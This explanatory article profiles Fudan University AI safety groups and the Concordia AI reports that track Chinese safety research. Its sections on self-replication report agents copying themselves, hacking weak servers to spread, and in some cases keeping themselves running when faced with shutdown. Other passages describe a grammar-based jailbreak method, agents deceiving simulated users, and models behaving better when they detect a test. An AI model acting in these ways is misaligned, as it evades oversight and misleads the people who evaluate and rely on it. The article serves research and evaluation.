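# Fudan University researchers in AI safety and large language models

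## The three Fudan groups and how Concordia AI tracks their work

Fudan University is a public research university in Shanghai. Three groups of its computer scientists study large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language, and the risks they bring. Yang Min and Pan Xudong come from computer security and test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as self-replication, in which a system creates a separate, running copy of itself without human help. Qiu Xipeng led the development of MOSS, an early Chinese chatbot, and now leads a team called OpenMOSS. Xiao Yanghua runs the Knowledge Works Lab, which studies how machines store and use knowledge.

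Readers outside China can follow this work through the reports of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that counts Chinese papers on AI safety and names the groups behind many of them. It names the larger group to which Qiu belongs, but the standing of the other two Fudan groups in its counts is much harder to determine.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot take it back after release. An AI agent is an LLM connected to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions and values. Testing for dangerous abilities is separate from alignment, because a well-behaved system may still be able to do something harmful.

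### The people and their laboratories

Yang Min is Executive Dean of the College of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence, according to his Fudan University profile, *Yang Min* (July 2026). He works on cybersecurity, including operating systems, malware, software vulnerabilities and the security of AI systems, and has more than 60 papers at the field's four leading international conferences. Pan Xudong received his doctorate from Fudan in 2023 under Yang and Zhang Mi. In late 2024, his homepage, *Dr. Xudong Pan 潘旭东 博士*, listed him as an assistant professor in the System Software and Security Lab, with AI security and safety as his research focus. He won a doctoral prize for work on how language models leak private data, which dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

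OpenMOSS is the team of Qiu Xipeng, a professor of computer science who works on natural language processing (NLP). It is part of Fudan NLP, a larger group whose other senior members include Huang Xuanjing, Zhang Qi and Gui Tao. They also publish on safety. ToolSword, a framework for finding safety problems in LLMs that use tools, is their work and not Qiu's, so "Fudan NLP" on a list does not necessarily mean OpenMOSS.

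Xiao Yanghua, also a professor of computer science, built the Knowledge Works Lab around knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. The lab's interests now include what knowledge LLMs contain and how well they reason with it.

Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance is a separate policy body within the Fudan Development Institute, although the center's website includes Yang's profile. Yao (2026) wrote *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* at the center with colleagues.

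### How Concordia AI chooses papers and groups

Concordia AI is a social enterprise that advises on AI safety and governance in China, helps build the technical field there and promotes international cooperation. In October 2026, a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

Concordia AI takes part in the field it surveys. It organised a fellowship on AI safety and alignment, and it serves as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of a government-backed industry alliance. This gives Concordia some reason to want Chinese safety research to look active. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said that no government or political group funds it and that none of the paid work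 related to the report. Concordia also published its list of papers alongside the report, which protects readers better than the disclosure does because anyone can dispute an entry.

The 2024 edition came out on 14 May and describes its method in enough detail to follow. The staff first limited the scope to what they called frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering. They excluded GPT-3 as not capable enough and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as low-risk.

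They then collected papers and preprints on frontier models from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. Concordia AI acknowledged that the restriction to frontier models excluded many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, but it wanted a clearly defined dataset. The staff sorted the papers into research directions: alignment, robustness to attack or disturbance, "systemic safety" (watermarking and misuse in science, for instance) and monitoring. Monitoring covers evaluations, which test what a model can do, and interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

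Concordia AI identified research groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, because in computer science the senior researcher who guided a project is usually listed near the end. It calls these people anchor authors. It counted a group as a key research group if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more frontier AI safety papers.

That rule credits one productive professor and gives nothing for breadth. A group with a single member who had guided three papers would pass, while a group with ten senior members who had each guided two would fail. The rule can also leave out the person who did most of the work. Pan's publication list lists the self-replication preprint under Pan, Jiarun Dai, Yihe Fan and Min Yang, in that order. Only the last three names count, so Pan would earn no anchor credit for his best-known paper, though the laboratory could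 still qualify through Yang.

Eleven groups met the threshold of three papers in a year. That threshold is low in absolute terms, but the field was small. Concordia AI counted an average of 6 papers a month over the first seven months of the period and nearly 15 a month over the next six, or roughly 130 in all.

Concordia also looked for signs of quality, checking whether a group's anchor authors had won or been in the running for best-paper awards at nine leading machine learning conferences, and whether they ranked in the top 2% of their subfield on a Stanford University citation index. Eight of the eleven groups, including Fudan NLP, had someone with at least one of these honours. Concordia's staff called the measures "incomplete and lagging". The measures also cover a researcher's whole career, so they are weak evidence about any particular safety paper. The awards measure is also poorly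 suited to researchers like Yang, who publishes mainly at security conferences.

### One Chinese term for safety and security

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*) can mean AI safety or AI security. Concordia AI defined safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, including accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the AI systems themselves against attack and compromise. Where the meaning was unclear in a Chinese text, its staff translated the term as "AI safety/security".

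The report covers safety and leaves out the cybersecurity of model weights, the data security of AI models and the physical security of the sites where companies develop them. It includes two topics on the border between safety and security: the misuse of frontier AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and the robustness of frontier systems to adversarial attack.

The System Software and Security Lab does work on both sides of this border. Much of its output is ordinary software security, which no reasonable definition of frontier AI safety would include. Its publications page for 2025, *论文发表* by 系统软件与安全实验室 (the lab's Chinese name), lists a study of a flaw that lets attackers skip the login step in Java web applications and another of aggressive advertising in mini-games.

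Some papers are harder to classify. *RAG-Thief*, which Pan and Yang co-wrote, describes an agent-based attack that extracts private data from applications in which an LLM looks up documents before it answers. A reader could exclude it as data security or include it as research on robustness to adversarial attack. Because a group needs three papers to be listed, two or three such judgements can determine whether it appears.

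The lab, 系统软件与安全实验室, also lists among its results a safety ranking of general-purpose large models, a test set tied to China's national standard for large-model safety, and a security leaderboard for agents that use the web. A count of papers would miss these, but some may have more practical effect than a conference paper, since a developer can run its own model against a test set.

Security laboratories can still qualify as key groups under Concordia's method. The AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University joined the list in 2024. A professor from that lab had worked with an international team on the risks of LLM agents in science, a topic well within Concordia's scope. Concordia judges each paper by its subject, not by the type of laboratory that produced it. A security laboratory's total therefore understates how much it works on 安全 in the Chinese sense, and is a better guide to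 how much of that work concerns severe risks from advanced models.

### Fudan's place from 2023 to 2026

Concordia released the first edition on 23 October 2023, according to its newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #4*. An online forum post from the time, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, described the edition as about 160 pages long and named the publisher as Concordia Consulting. That edition listed 13 groups.

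Fudan NLP was almost certainly one of the 13 groups in the 2023 edition, because it was on the 2024 list of 11 and was not one of the groups added that year. Concordia AI explained in the 2024 edition that it had removed five groups for lack of relevant publications, merged two Tsinghua University groups whose relevant work was led by the same professor, and added four: the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong, a ByteDance team, a Peking University lab and Tsinghua's language processing lab. This doesn't establish whether another Fudan group was among the five removed.

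Fudan NLP stayed on the list even though the standard for inclusion had risen. It is also the only Fudan group that the 2024 edition names in its chapter on technical research, where Concordia credits it with papers on unlearning, watermarking, tool safety and aligning agents to social norms. Those papers come from both Qiu's team and his colleagues, so the listing is good evidence that the group was doing safety research by early 2024 but much weaker evidence about OpenMOSS alone.

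There is less evidence for the period after May 2024. *Chinese AI*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, confirms that a 2025 edition followed, but it is unconfirmed which Fudan groups that edition lists.

The same gap exists for the 2026 edition, which Concordia announced on 14 July in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, together with an interactive companion website. EconoTimes, in *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), reported that the new edition identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten. Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. The article doesn't mention any Fudan group. Fudan NLP is probably still listed, since the list is long and most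 of the groups are at universities, but this is a guess.

The number of papers has grown, though the size of the increase depends on the starting point. The Cognitive Revolution's 2026 episode *Nathan Goes to China* describes a rise from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026, which its notes call more than tenfold. But the 2024 edition put the average for April to October 2023 at 6 a month. The April 2026 figure is a little over nine times that average and about four times the early 2024 rate of 15 a month. Comparing a single month with a half-year average is also unreliable, because conference deadlines bunch papers together.

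All these figures are counts of published research. As EconoTimes pointed out, they do not measure funding or the number of full-time jobs outside established institutions. Each paper counts once, whether it is a minor variation on a known attack or a result that governments go on to discuss. The counts also exclude work on small models, which Concordia AI gave as one reason interpretability research appeared so scarce in its 2024 data. This affects OpenMOSS, which does interpretability research. Public argument about AI, a large part of Xiao's contribution, is not counted either.

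The two most prominent safety papers from Yang and Pan's laboratory appeared between the periods covered by Concordia's 2024 and 2026 editions. The self-replication preprint dates from December 2024, and *Evaluation Faking*, about models that behave differently when they detect a test, first appeared in May 2025. The 2024 edition's collection ended in May 2024, and the 2026 edition covers July 2025 to June 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution. If Concordia applied its threshold to each period separately, the two papers could have helped the laboratory qualify for the 2025 list, but a place on the 2026 list would have to depend on newer work.

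## Yang Min and Pan Xudong's tests of AI self-replication

In December 2024, the System Software and Security Lab released the preprint that made the lab known outside China. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported that two AI agents had made working copies of themselves without human help. One agent ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, both open-weight models.

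The team connected each model to agent scaffolding, the software and prompts that turn an LLM into an agent. Their scaffolding let the model run commands on a Linux computer until the model declared the task finished.

For each trial, a researcher told the agent to replicate itself, gave it no procedure to follow and did not step in again. A trial succeeded if it ended with a second system that kept running, worked like the original and did not depend on it. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five. Neither agent refused in any trial. In some of its failed trials, the Llama agent either did not start a second copy of the language model or substituted a dummy program for it. One failed trial ended when an agent shut down its own model while trying to clear a suspected software conflict.

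The first runs used two computers on a local network. For security reasons, the team then moved to a single isolated machine, where it ran the ten counted trials per model. The 50% and 90% success rates therefore measure how often an agent could start a second copy of itself on the same machine, not how often it could copy itself to another computer.

### Thirty-two systems in March 2025

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) was a larger follow-up with a harder task. It defined self-replication as an AI system autonomously creating a running, separate copy of itself, with the same functionality, on a target device to which it has access. Much of the later argument is about the condition that the system has access to the device.

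The team divided the task into four milestones:

1. Resource acquisition: the agent logs in to an authentication service and so obtains the target device.
2. File transfer: it moves its own code and the model's parameters to the target.
3. Model deployment: it installs the software that the model needs and starts the model there.
4. Agent start-up: it starts the scaffolding on the target, so that the copy can accept tasks.

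Each system received a success rate and a milestone score, which was the average number of milestone tasks it passed. The milestone score distinguishes a system that nearly finished from one that never got started.

Each model had ten trials, with a limit of two hours for models above 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for the rest. The target for the copy was a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer, on the same physical server as the original. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list, so the agent had to work out which ones were missing. At the end, both the model and the agent program had to be running in the container, and a tester sent the copy a greeting to check that it responded. The team then wiped the environment before the next trial.

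All 32 models were open-weight because an agent built on a proprietary model such as OpenAI's o1 would not meet the definition of self-replication. It could copy its scaffolding, but the copy would still send its queries to the company's servers and would stop working if the company switched them off.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 32B each had a 70% success rate. Qwen 2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, had a 30% success rate.

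Pan and colleagues reported that success rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion, the size of Mistral Large. The 10% is presumably the score of Microsoft's Phi-4, since the only other model of about 14 billion parameters on their list scored 30%. If so, the comparison is between two companies' models. It also leaves out the model that scored 30% and a 32-billion-parameter model that matched Mistral Large, so size alone is a poor guide to success in these tests.

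General capability is a somewhat better predictor of success. Success rates had a correlation of 0.694 with scores on LiveBench, a public test of coding, mathematics, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction-following, so differences in LiveBench score account for about half of the variation in success. No system with an average score below 39 succeeded. Llama 3.3 70B had a milestone score 32% higher than Llama 3.1 70B, an older model of the same size.

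The March paper gives inconsistent counts of successful systems (11 or nine), models (32 or 30) and model families (nine or eight). The team may have added two DeepSeek models late, both of which succeeded, without updating the rest of the text. This is a guess, but it would explain all three discrepancies and make 11 of 32 the correct figure.

### How much ten trials can show

Ten trials per model is a small number. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For one success in ten, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which one success or none would occur only 2.5% of the time:

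(1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025

This gives *p* ≈ 0.45. The same calculation from the other side gives a lower limit of about 0.3%.

| Result | Successes in ten trials | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, December 2024 | 5 | 19% to 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, December 2024 | 9 | 55% to 99.7% |
| Lowest reported rate at 14 billion parameters, March 2025 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, March 2025 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
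| Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 32B, March 2025 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| Any system that never succeeded, March 2025 | 0 | 0% to 31% |

The December gap between Qwen and Llama could easily be luck. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good agents would show a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. For the March gap of one success against seven, the figure is about 2%, so that difference is probably real, although the researchers picked that pair out of 32 systems.

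The basic finding still holds, because one success is enough to show that a system can do the task. But the percentages are too rough to rank the models, and the systems that failed ten times may have needed more attempts.

### Whether the tests matched the companies' protocol

Pan and colleagues presented their results as a correction to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found in tests that their leading models could not complete key parts of self-replication. In the March abstract, they wrote that they followed "the same evaluation protocol". If they did, the success of weaker models would suggest that the companies had missed something.

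The Fudan team kept the general arrangement, in which a model is placed in scaffolding, given a task and left to complete it without help, but changed the planning prompts. The new prompts asked the model to plan three steps ahead and to list separately what it understood, what it lacked and what it had learned. In December the researchers called this a slight improvement. In March they described the scaffolding as generic, with no special design for dangerous capabilities, though they also listed the changes. The project page, Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, credits the result to "a novel capability elicitation technique" and an "optimized" scaffolding.

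These descriptions are partly compatible. "Generic" is a fair word for a prompt that improves planning in general and is not designed for self-replication. But the prompt can't be both a minor adjustment to the companies' method and the technique that solved what the researchers call a "long-standing open problem" on the project page. The researchers also complained, with reason, that the companies had not published enough detail about their scaffolding for others to reproduce the tests. Without that detail, nobody outside the companies could have followed the same protocol exactly, which weakens the researchers' claim to have used it.

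The models and the tasks also differed. The comparison does support the researchers' more modest point that a failed test may reflect weak scaffolding rather than a weak model. They also published their scaffolding in full, so other researchers can check that part of the work.

### Copying files and escaping control

A more basic objection is that copying files to a prepared machine is much easier than what people usually fear, which is an AI system escaping a secured company, finding or paying for computing power, and continuing to run there. The Fudan agents received the login details with their instructions. The target machine already had a graphics processor suitable for running large models, and each agent's own folder contained scripts for starting the model.

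Pan and colleagues replied with a table that breaks the four milestones into eight tasks and compares their test with those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. By their count, the Fudan test covers all eight tasks, while OpenAI's leaves out moving the scaffolding and starting the agent, and METR's leaves out handling outside requests. The other evaluators asked agents to install a different and usually smaller model, while the Fudan agents had to install their own. METR also gave its agents a cloud account, so the Fudan test was not the only one to provide access.

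This is a good answer to the objection that the Fudan task was easier than the companies' tests, but it doesn't address the objection that all these tests are easier than escape. Pan and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that they had supplied the computing power and that acquiring resources is a separate ability from self-replication. The name of the first milestone, "resource acquisition", therefore overstates the task, since the agent only had to log in. METR's account of the wider threat begins with an agent making money and buying computing power, and neither Fudan study tested that.

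Part of the objection does not apply to open-weight models, because anyone can already download their parameters and they have no company's security to escape. But for the same reason, one more copy of Qwen on one more computer adds little danger. The risk comes from copies that spread to machines without their owners' consent and that people cannot easily find and shut down.

### What later tests found

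The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, which uses separate tasks to test the skills that replication would need. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. Installation went well in the Fudan tests, and the ready-made scripts and prepared target probably explain some of the difference. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

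AISI also uses a narrower definition, under which a model must copy itself without being explicitly prompted. The main Fudan trials would not meet it, because a researcher told the model to replicate each time. Both Fudan papers also report a few cases in which a system copied itself or kept itself running when faced with shutdown. These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

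In September 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested whether AI agents tend to replicate themselves by placing them in working situations where replication might seem useful, such as a sudden spike in demand or a cut in the system's resources. More than half of the 21 models tended towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

The closest successor to the Fudan work came from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) noted that the Fudan agents had direct access to their target, whereas the Palisade agents had to break into it first. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 attempts (33%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, up from 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude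 agents copied a Qwen model because they had no access to their own parameters. In a separate run, a Qwen agent spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in under three hours.

These percentages exclude refusals. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, succeeded in 19% of the attempts in which it cooperated but only 7% of all attempts, because it refused 77 times out of 124. The refusals are weak evidence of whether developers have adopted the Fudan team's suggestion to train models to decline self-replication, since the Palisade task also involved breaking into a server.

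Palisade's targets were deliberately weak. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agents had the flaw's location. Air and colleagues thought the main obstacle in practice would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, compared the experiment to ordinary automated intrusion and said current models were too large for copying them to be practical yet. His objection about size is weaker for a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a single processor than for the largest systems.

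Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the March 2025 study in October 2026, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them independently rated whether it measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole ability and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They found the first reasonable and advised caution on the other two. Overall, they called the study weak evidence for autonomous replication. They gave RepliBench the same three ratings but read its results as weak evidence against autonomous replication, so they labelled the combined evidence "Speculative".

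That label records a disagreement between two studies and does not mean that replication is improbable. Uuk and colleagues stopped collecting studies in August 2025, so they did not grade the Palisade experiment, which included the break-in that the Fudan trials lacked. Together, the Fudan and Palisade results are strong evidence that current agents can copy themselves to poorly defended machines. It remains unclear whether they could keep doing so against real defences, and researchers can't responsibly test this on the open internet.

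### The laboratory's tests of unsafe answers and deception

Yang and Pan have built tests for several AI risks, including self-replication. JADE, the earliest of their LLM safety platforms, dates from November 2023. Zhang Mi, Pan and Yang took simple harmful questions and used grammar rules to make the sentences more complex without changing their meaning. Models that had refused the simple version often answered the complex one. Across three groups of Chinese and English-language models, the resulting questions drew unsafe answers about 70% of the time on average. The team selected questions that worked on several models at once, so this figure measures how well the attack works, not how often ordinary users see unsafe answers.

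OpenDeception, from April 2025, concerns agents that mislead people. Pan, Yang and two colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in five categories of everyday use, tested 11 models on them, and checked each model's written reasoning for signs of an intention to deceive. They found such signs in more than 80% of cases, and the deception succeeded in more than half. To avoid deceiving real people, the team had AI agents play the users, so the results don't show how many humans would have been fooled.

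The laboratory's *Evaluation Faking* study found that reasoning models recognised tests more often than other models did, and that agents with a simple memory scored higher on safety. That is a problem for all this work, because if models behave better when they detect a test, their safety scores will be too high. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), listed models' growing ability to tell tests from real use among the main developments of the previous year. The problem affects the self-replication trials less, because a model that behaved better under test would have copied itself less often.

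### Red lines and calls for international governance

In AI safety, a red line is an ability or behaviour that experts or governments say AI systems must not reach. Pan and colleagues took theirs from several international texts, which word it differently. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 called for strict control of self-replicating systems, not a ban. In a later, firmer consensus statement, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others said that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed forbidding even attempts at self-replication.

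Whether the Fudan systems crossed the red line depends on which text defines it. They copied themselves without assistance, so they had the ability that the consensus statement rules out. In the main trials, however, they acted on a human's instruction, which is a form of approval. The phrase "surpassed the self-replicating red line" is defensible as a statement about ability, but it would be wrong as a description of AI systems escaping human control.

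Companies have meanwhile given this threshold less weight. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

In the December 2024 preprint, Yang, Pan and their co-authors called for urgent international collaboration on governing self-replication. In March 2025 they asked for a shared, more systematic account of the threat and for regulations on controlling self-replicating systems. They also suggested technical measures, such as removing material about LLMs and agents from training data, but acknowledged that this would make models worse at coding.

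Their project page mixes the warning with a lot of promotion. It warns of existential risk but presents the work as the first self-replicating AI and an inspiration to researchers, with possible benefits for planetary exploration. It also says the group advanced consensus on the issue alongside Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the February 2025 AI Action Summit in France, but identifies no resulting agreement.

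Pan's part in a more recent effort is easier to verify. He is one of more than 100 contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report published in July after a meeting in May. The contributors said that rival companies and countries often share an interest in research on managing AI risks, and they called for clear red lines on loss of control that evaluators can test.

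## Qiu Xipeng's MOSS model and the safety research around it

MOSS, a project led by Qiu, was one of the first Chinese chatbots open to the public after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Sun, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *MOSS* as a 16-billion-parameter model built by a university team that could not afford to pay people to write its training data. MOSS is very weak by today's standards, but its history shows how early developers tried to make a chatbot safe on a small budget.

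### How the team built MOSS

The team started from CodeGen-16B, a model for English and program code, and spent two months training it further on 128 Nvidia A100 processors. The training text came to about 680 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Only about 15% of it was Chinese, because the researchers expected knowledge to carry over from English. They reported that the resulting base model could state facts in Chinese that its training data contained only in English, though they called this result preliminary and gave no figures.

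A base model only continues text, so the researchers used a second stage of training to teach MOSS to hold a conversation. They wrote 188 sample requests by hand and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 expand them into more than a million. The OpenAI model then wrote whole conversations, including the user's lines. Its instructions described an assistant that was always polite and harmless and that explained its refusals.

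The team aimed to make MOSS "helpful, honest, and harmless", but treated the three goals very unequally. For honesty, they mostly wanted MOSS to state facts about itself correctly, such as its name and developer. Harmlessness required examples of harmful requests, which text-davinci-003 tended not to write, so the team used 38,873 English ones that people had written to test Anthropic's models. About half of the other prompts were in Chinese.

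The team put this early version online and collected about 100,000 real requests. It selected about 10,000 of them and had gpt-3.5-turbo write 1.1 million new conversations based on them. About 7% of these conversations dealt with harmlessness and 0.5% with honesty.

In the third stage, the team collected replies from six models of very different quality and had GPT-4 compare them in pairs. They trained a scoring model on these comparisons and used it to label MOSS's training replies from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. They then trained MOSS to produce replies matching a given label, and in use the software always set the label to 100. This worked about as well as standard reinforcement learning and needed less computing power. The team aimed this stage at helpfulness, so MOSS's harmlessness came mainly from the second stage.

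On 1,200 real requests, the second-stage model beat gpt-3.5-turbo 27% of the time, tied 32% and lost 41%. It also produced less toxic text than four other models, including GPT-3. But the toxicity test measures whether a model completes sentences offensively, which is weak evidence of whether it would help someone do something dangerous.

A later version of MOSS could use a search engine, a calculator, an equation solver and an image generator. Written instructions specified which tools were on. With the calculator off, the model still tried to use it in 29% of tests, and the team relied on the surrounding software to ignore those attempts. Software was the right place to enforce the restriction, and it still is for today's agents.

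### The launch and the open release

MOSS went online on 20 February 2023, and the rush of users crashed its server. Sun and colleagues give that date, as does SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023). However, the SHINE article opens with a briefing "on Thursday, a week after its soft launch", and Fudan posted it on 15 March, so a reader could easily place the launch in early March. A Shanghai government website posted the same text two days later, as Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot has potential for enterprise application* (2023). Both pages are probably late copies of an older article. The team gave MOSS a different date, 7 February, as its "birthday" in its training conversations.

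The developers quickly admitted that MOSS made more factual errors than ChatGPT and that its answers were uneven, especially in Chinese. Sun Tianxiang, a leading developer, said the next version should "raise the lower limit". The article attributed the factual errors partly to MOSS's smaller size and gave ChatGPT 175 billion parameters, but that is the published size of GPT-3. Sun and colleagues list ChatGPT's size as unknown.

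The developers planned to release MOSS openly at the end of March, and the version with tools followed on 19 April. The model's parameters and code are now public. In their comparison of open models, Sun and colleagues date MOSS to 20 February, four days before Meta's LLaMA, but on that day the public could use MOSS only through a website. The comparison therefore makes MOSS's open release look earlier than it was.

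### From a chatbot to speech and video

Qiu's team now works on much more than text. OpenMOSS describes itself as a research group under the Shanghai Innovation Institution, an organisation for AI research and education. It says it works closely with Fudan and with MOSI Intelligence, the company Qiu founded with students. On its website, OpenMoss Lab still presents itself as Qiu's group at Fudan and traces its origin to Fudan NLP.

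By July 2026, the team had released models that answer questions about audio, converse directly in speech, generate sound effects and respond to video in real time. The models are fairly small, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters for audio and about 11 billion for video. One of the speech generators can copy a person's voice, which creates a risk of impersonation. The group's earlier safety papers are all about text and do not address this risk.

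In its Spring 2024 report, Concordia AI describes safety work by Fudan NLP but names only ToolSword. Three other papers from the period, on social norms, watermarking and unlearning, fit the remaining descriptions. Qiu is the corresponding author of the papers on social norms and watermarking, while his colleagues wrote ToolSword and the unlearning paper.

### Selecting agents that follow social norms

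Developers usually align a model with a fixed set of human preferences, but social norms change. *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping a population of agents in which those that fit the current norms replace those that don't. The method changes the agents' descriptions and memories but not the underlying LLM.

The simulated society runs from 2000 to 2050, with a new norm each decade. The norm for 2020, for example, is to make environmental sustainability a priority. The method works as follows:

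1. Each agent starts with a written personality, career and set of values. Some are unhelpful, such as a tendency to blame others.
2. The agents act in the simulated society and store what happens in memory.
3. Every two simulated years, each agent answers a questionnaire about the current norm. Another LLM, the observer, reads the answers along with the agent's profile and history, then gives the agent a fitness score and written feedback.
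4. The lowest-scoring agents leave the population. In one run with ten agents, half left each time.
5. Pairs of high-scoring agents produce replacements. A new agent inherits each trait from one parent or the other with equal probability, and an LLM may then rewrite the trait. In the same run, the chance of this mutation was 80%.
6. At the end of the decade, the behaviour of the top agents and a fixed "direction" set by the researchers produce the next norm.

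If Λ is the current population, P the group that leaves and O the new agents, the next population is

Λ′ = (Λ \ P) ∪ O

Li and colleagues compared the method with ReAct and Reflexion, two ways of building agents that learn from feedback. Both did worse when the norm changed, because their memories still reflected the previous decade. The evolving population's performance stayed fairly stable, probably because some of its agents usually suited the new norm already. Its scores on ordinary tasks also rose, although the researchers used only 50 examples from each of three test sets.

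A serious problem with the fitness score is that selecting on it may favour agents that write what the observer likes. In one example set in the 2040s, when the norm was to strengthen democracy, a "Quantum Reality Architect" survived with a score of 5 out of 7, while an "Augmented Reality Experience Designer" with a score of 3 did not. Both had written a paragraph of good intentions, and the designer's idea of virtual tours of government buildings was arguably more concrete. GPT-4's scores were close to those of human judges, but the team mostly used the cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo.

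The norms also evolved less than the title suggests. To make the experiments repeatable, the team wrote the norms and questions in advance for most runs, skipping step 6, and let norms develop in only three scenarios. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), discusses the method under emergent norms, a label that fits the design better than it fits most of the experiments.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it would align agents with whatever norm the society held. Li and colleagues recognised that this norm could become unethical and said regulators would need to monitor it and intervene. That leaves the hardest part of alignment, deciding which values are acceptable, to people outside the system. Researchers have since tried evolving the rules instead of the agents. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, a program proposes changes to a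 rulebook for six agents, tests them in a simulation and keeps the ones that help.

### Hiding a watermark in rounding errors

*Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a watermark meant to stop people from misusing open-weight models or breaking their licences. The watermark is in the model itself, so it does not help identify AI-written text.

The method relies on quantization, which saves memory by rounding a model's parameters to whole numbers between −127 and 127. If the largest parameter in a row is 1.27, each parameter in that row is multiplied by 100 and rounded, so 0.503 becomes 50. Any value between 0.496 and 0.504 also becomes 50, so the original parameter can change within that range without affecting the rounded version.

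The researchers trained a watermark into the model's full-precision weights, using only changes small enough to disappear when the weights are rounded. The full-precision model then printed a warning message whatever the user typed, while the rounded model worked normally. A developer could therefore publish a model that people can run in its rounded form but cannot easily adapt.

The watermark appeared in 100% of tests on GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and in 81% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. But further training easily removed it. The watermark appeared in 0% of tests after training on the original data and in 2% after training on different data. Li and colleagues say in their introduction that further training would have difficulty removing the watermark, which their results contradict. They later acknowledge the weakness and argue that the extra training might damage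 the model. As it stands, the method would deter only users who make no serious effort to remove the watermark.

### Training on harmful data without learning from it

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, which is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) countered this by making the model behave harmfully during fine-tuning, so that it had no harmful behavior left to learn from the examples.

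A model learns by correcting its errors, so its parameters barely change if it already gives the answer in the training data. The team therefore trained a small set of extra parameters, which it called security vectors, on 100 harmful examples. During fine-tuning, the security vectors are switched on but kept fixed, and they produce the harmful answers. The model's own parameters still learn from the harmless data. The developer then removes the security vectors, which also removes the harmful behaviour.

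The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 harmful examples. The model's answers to harmful requests received the worst possible harmfulness score 55% of the time without the vectors and never with them. When the team mixed the harmful examples with a harmless new task, the model still learned the task perfectly. It got slightly worse at mathematics with or without the vectors.

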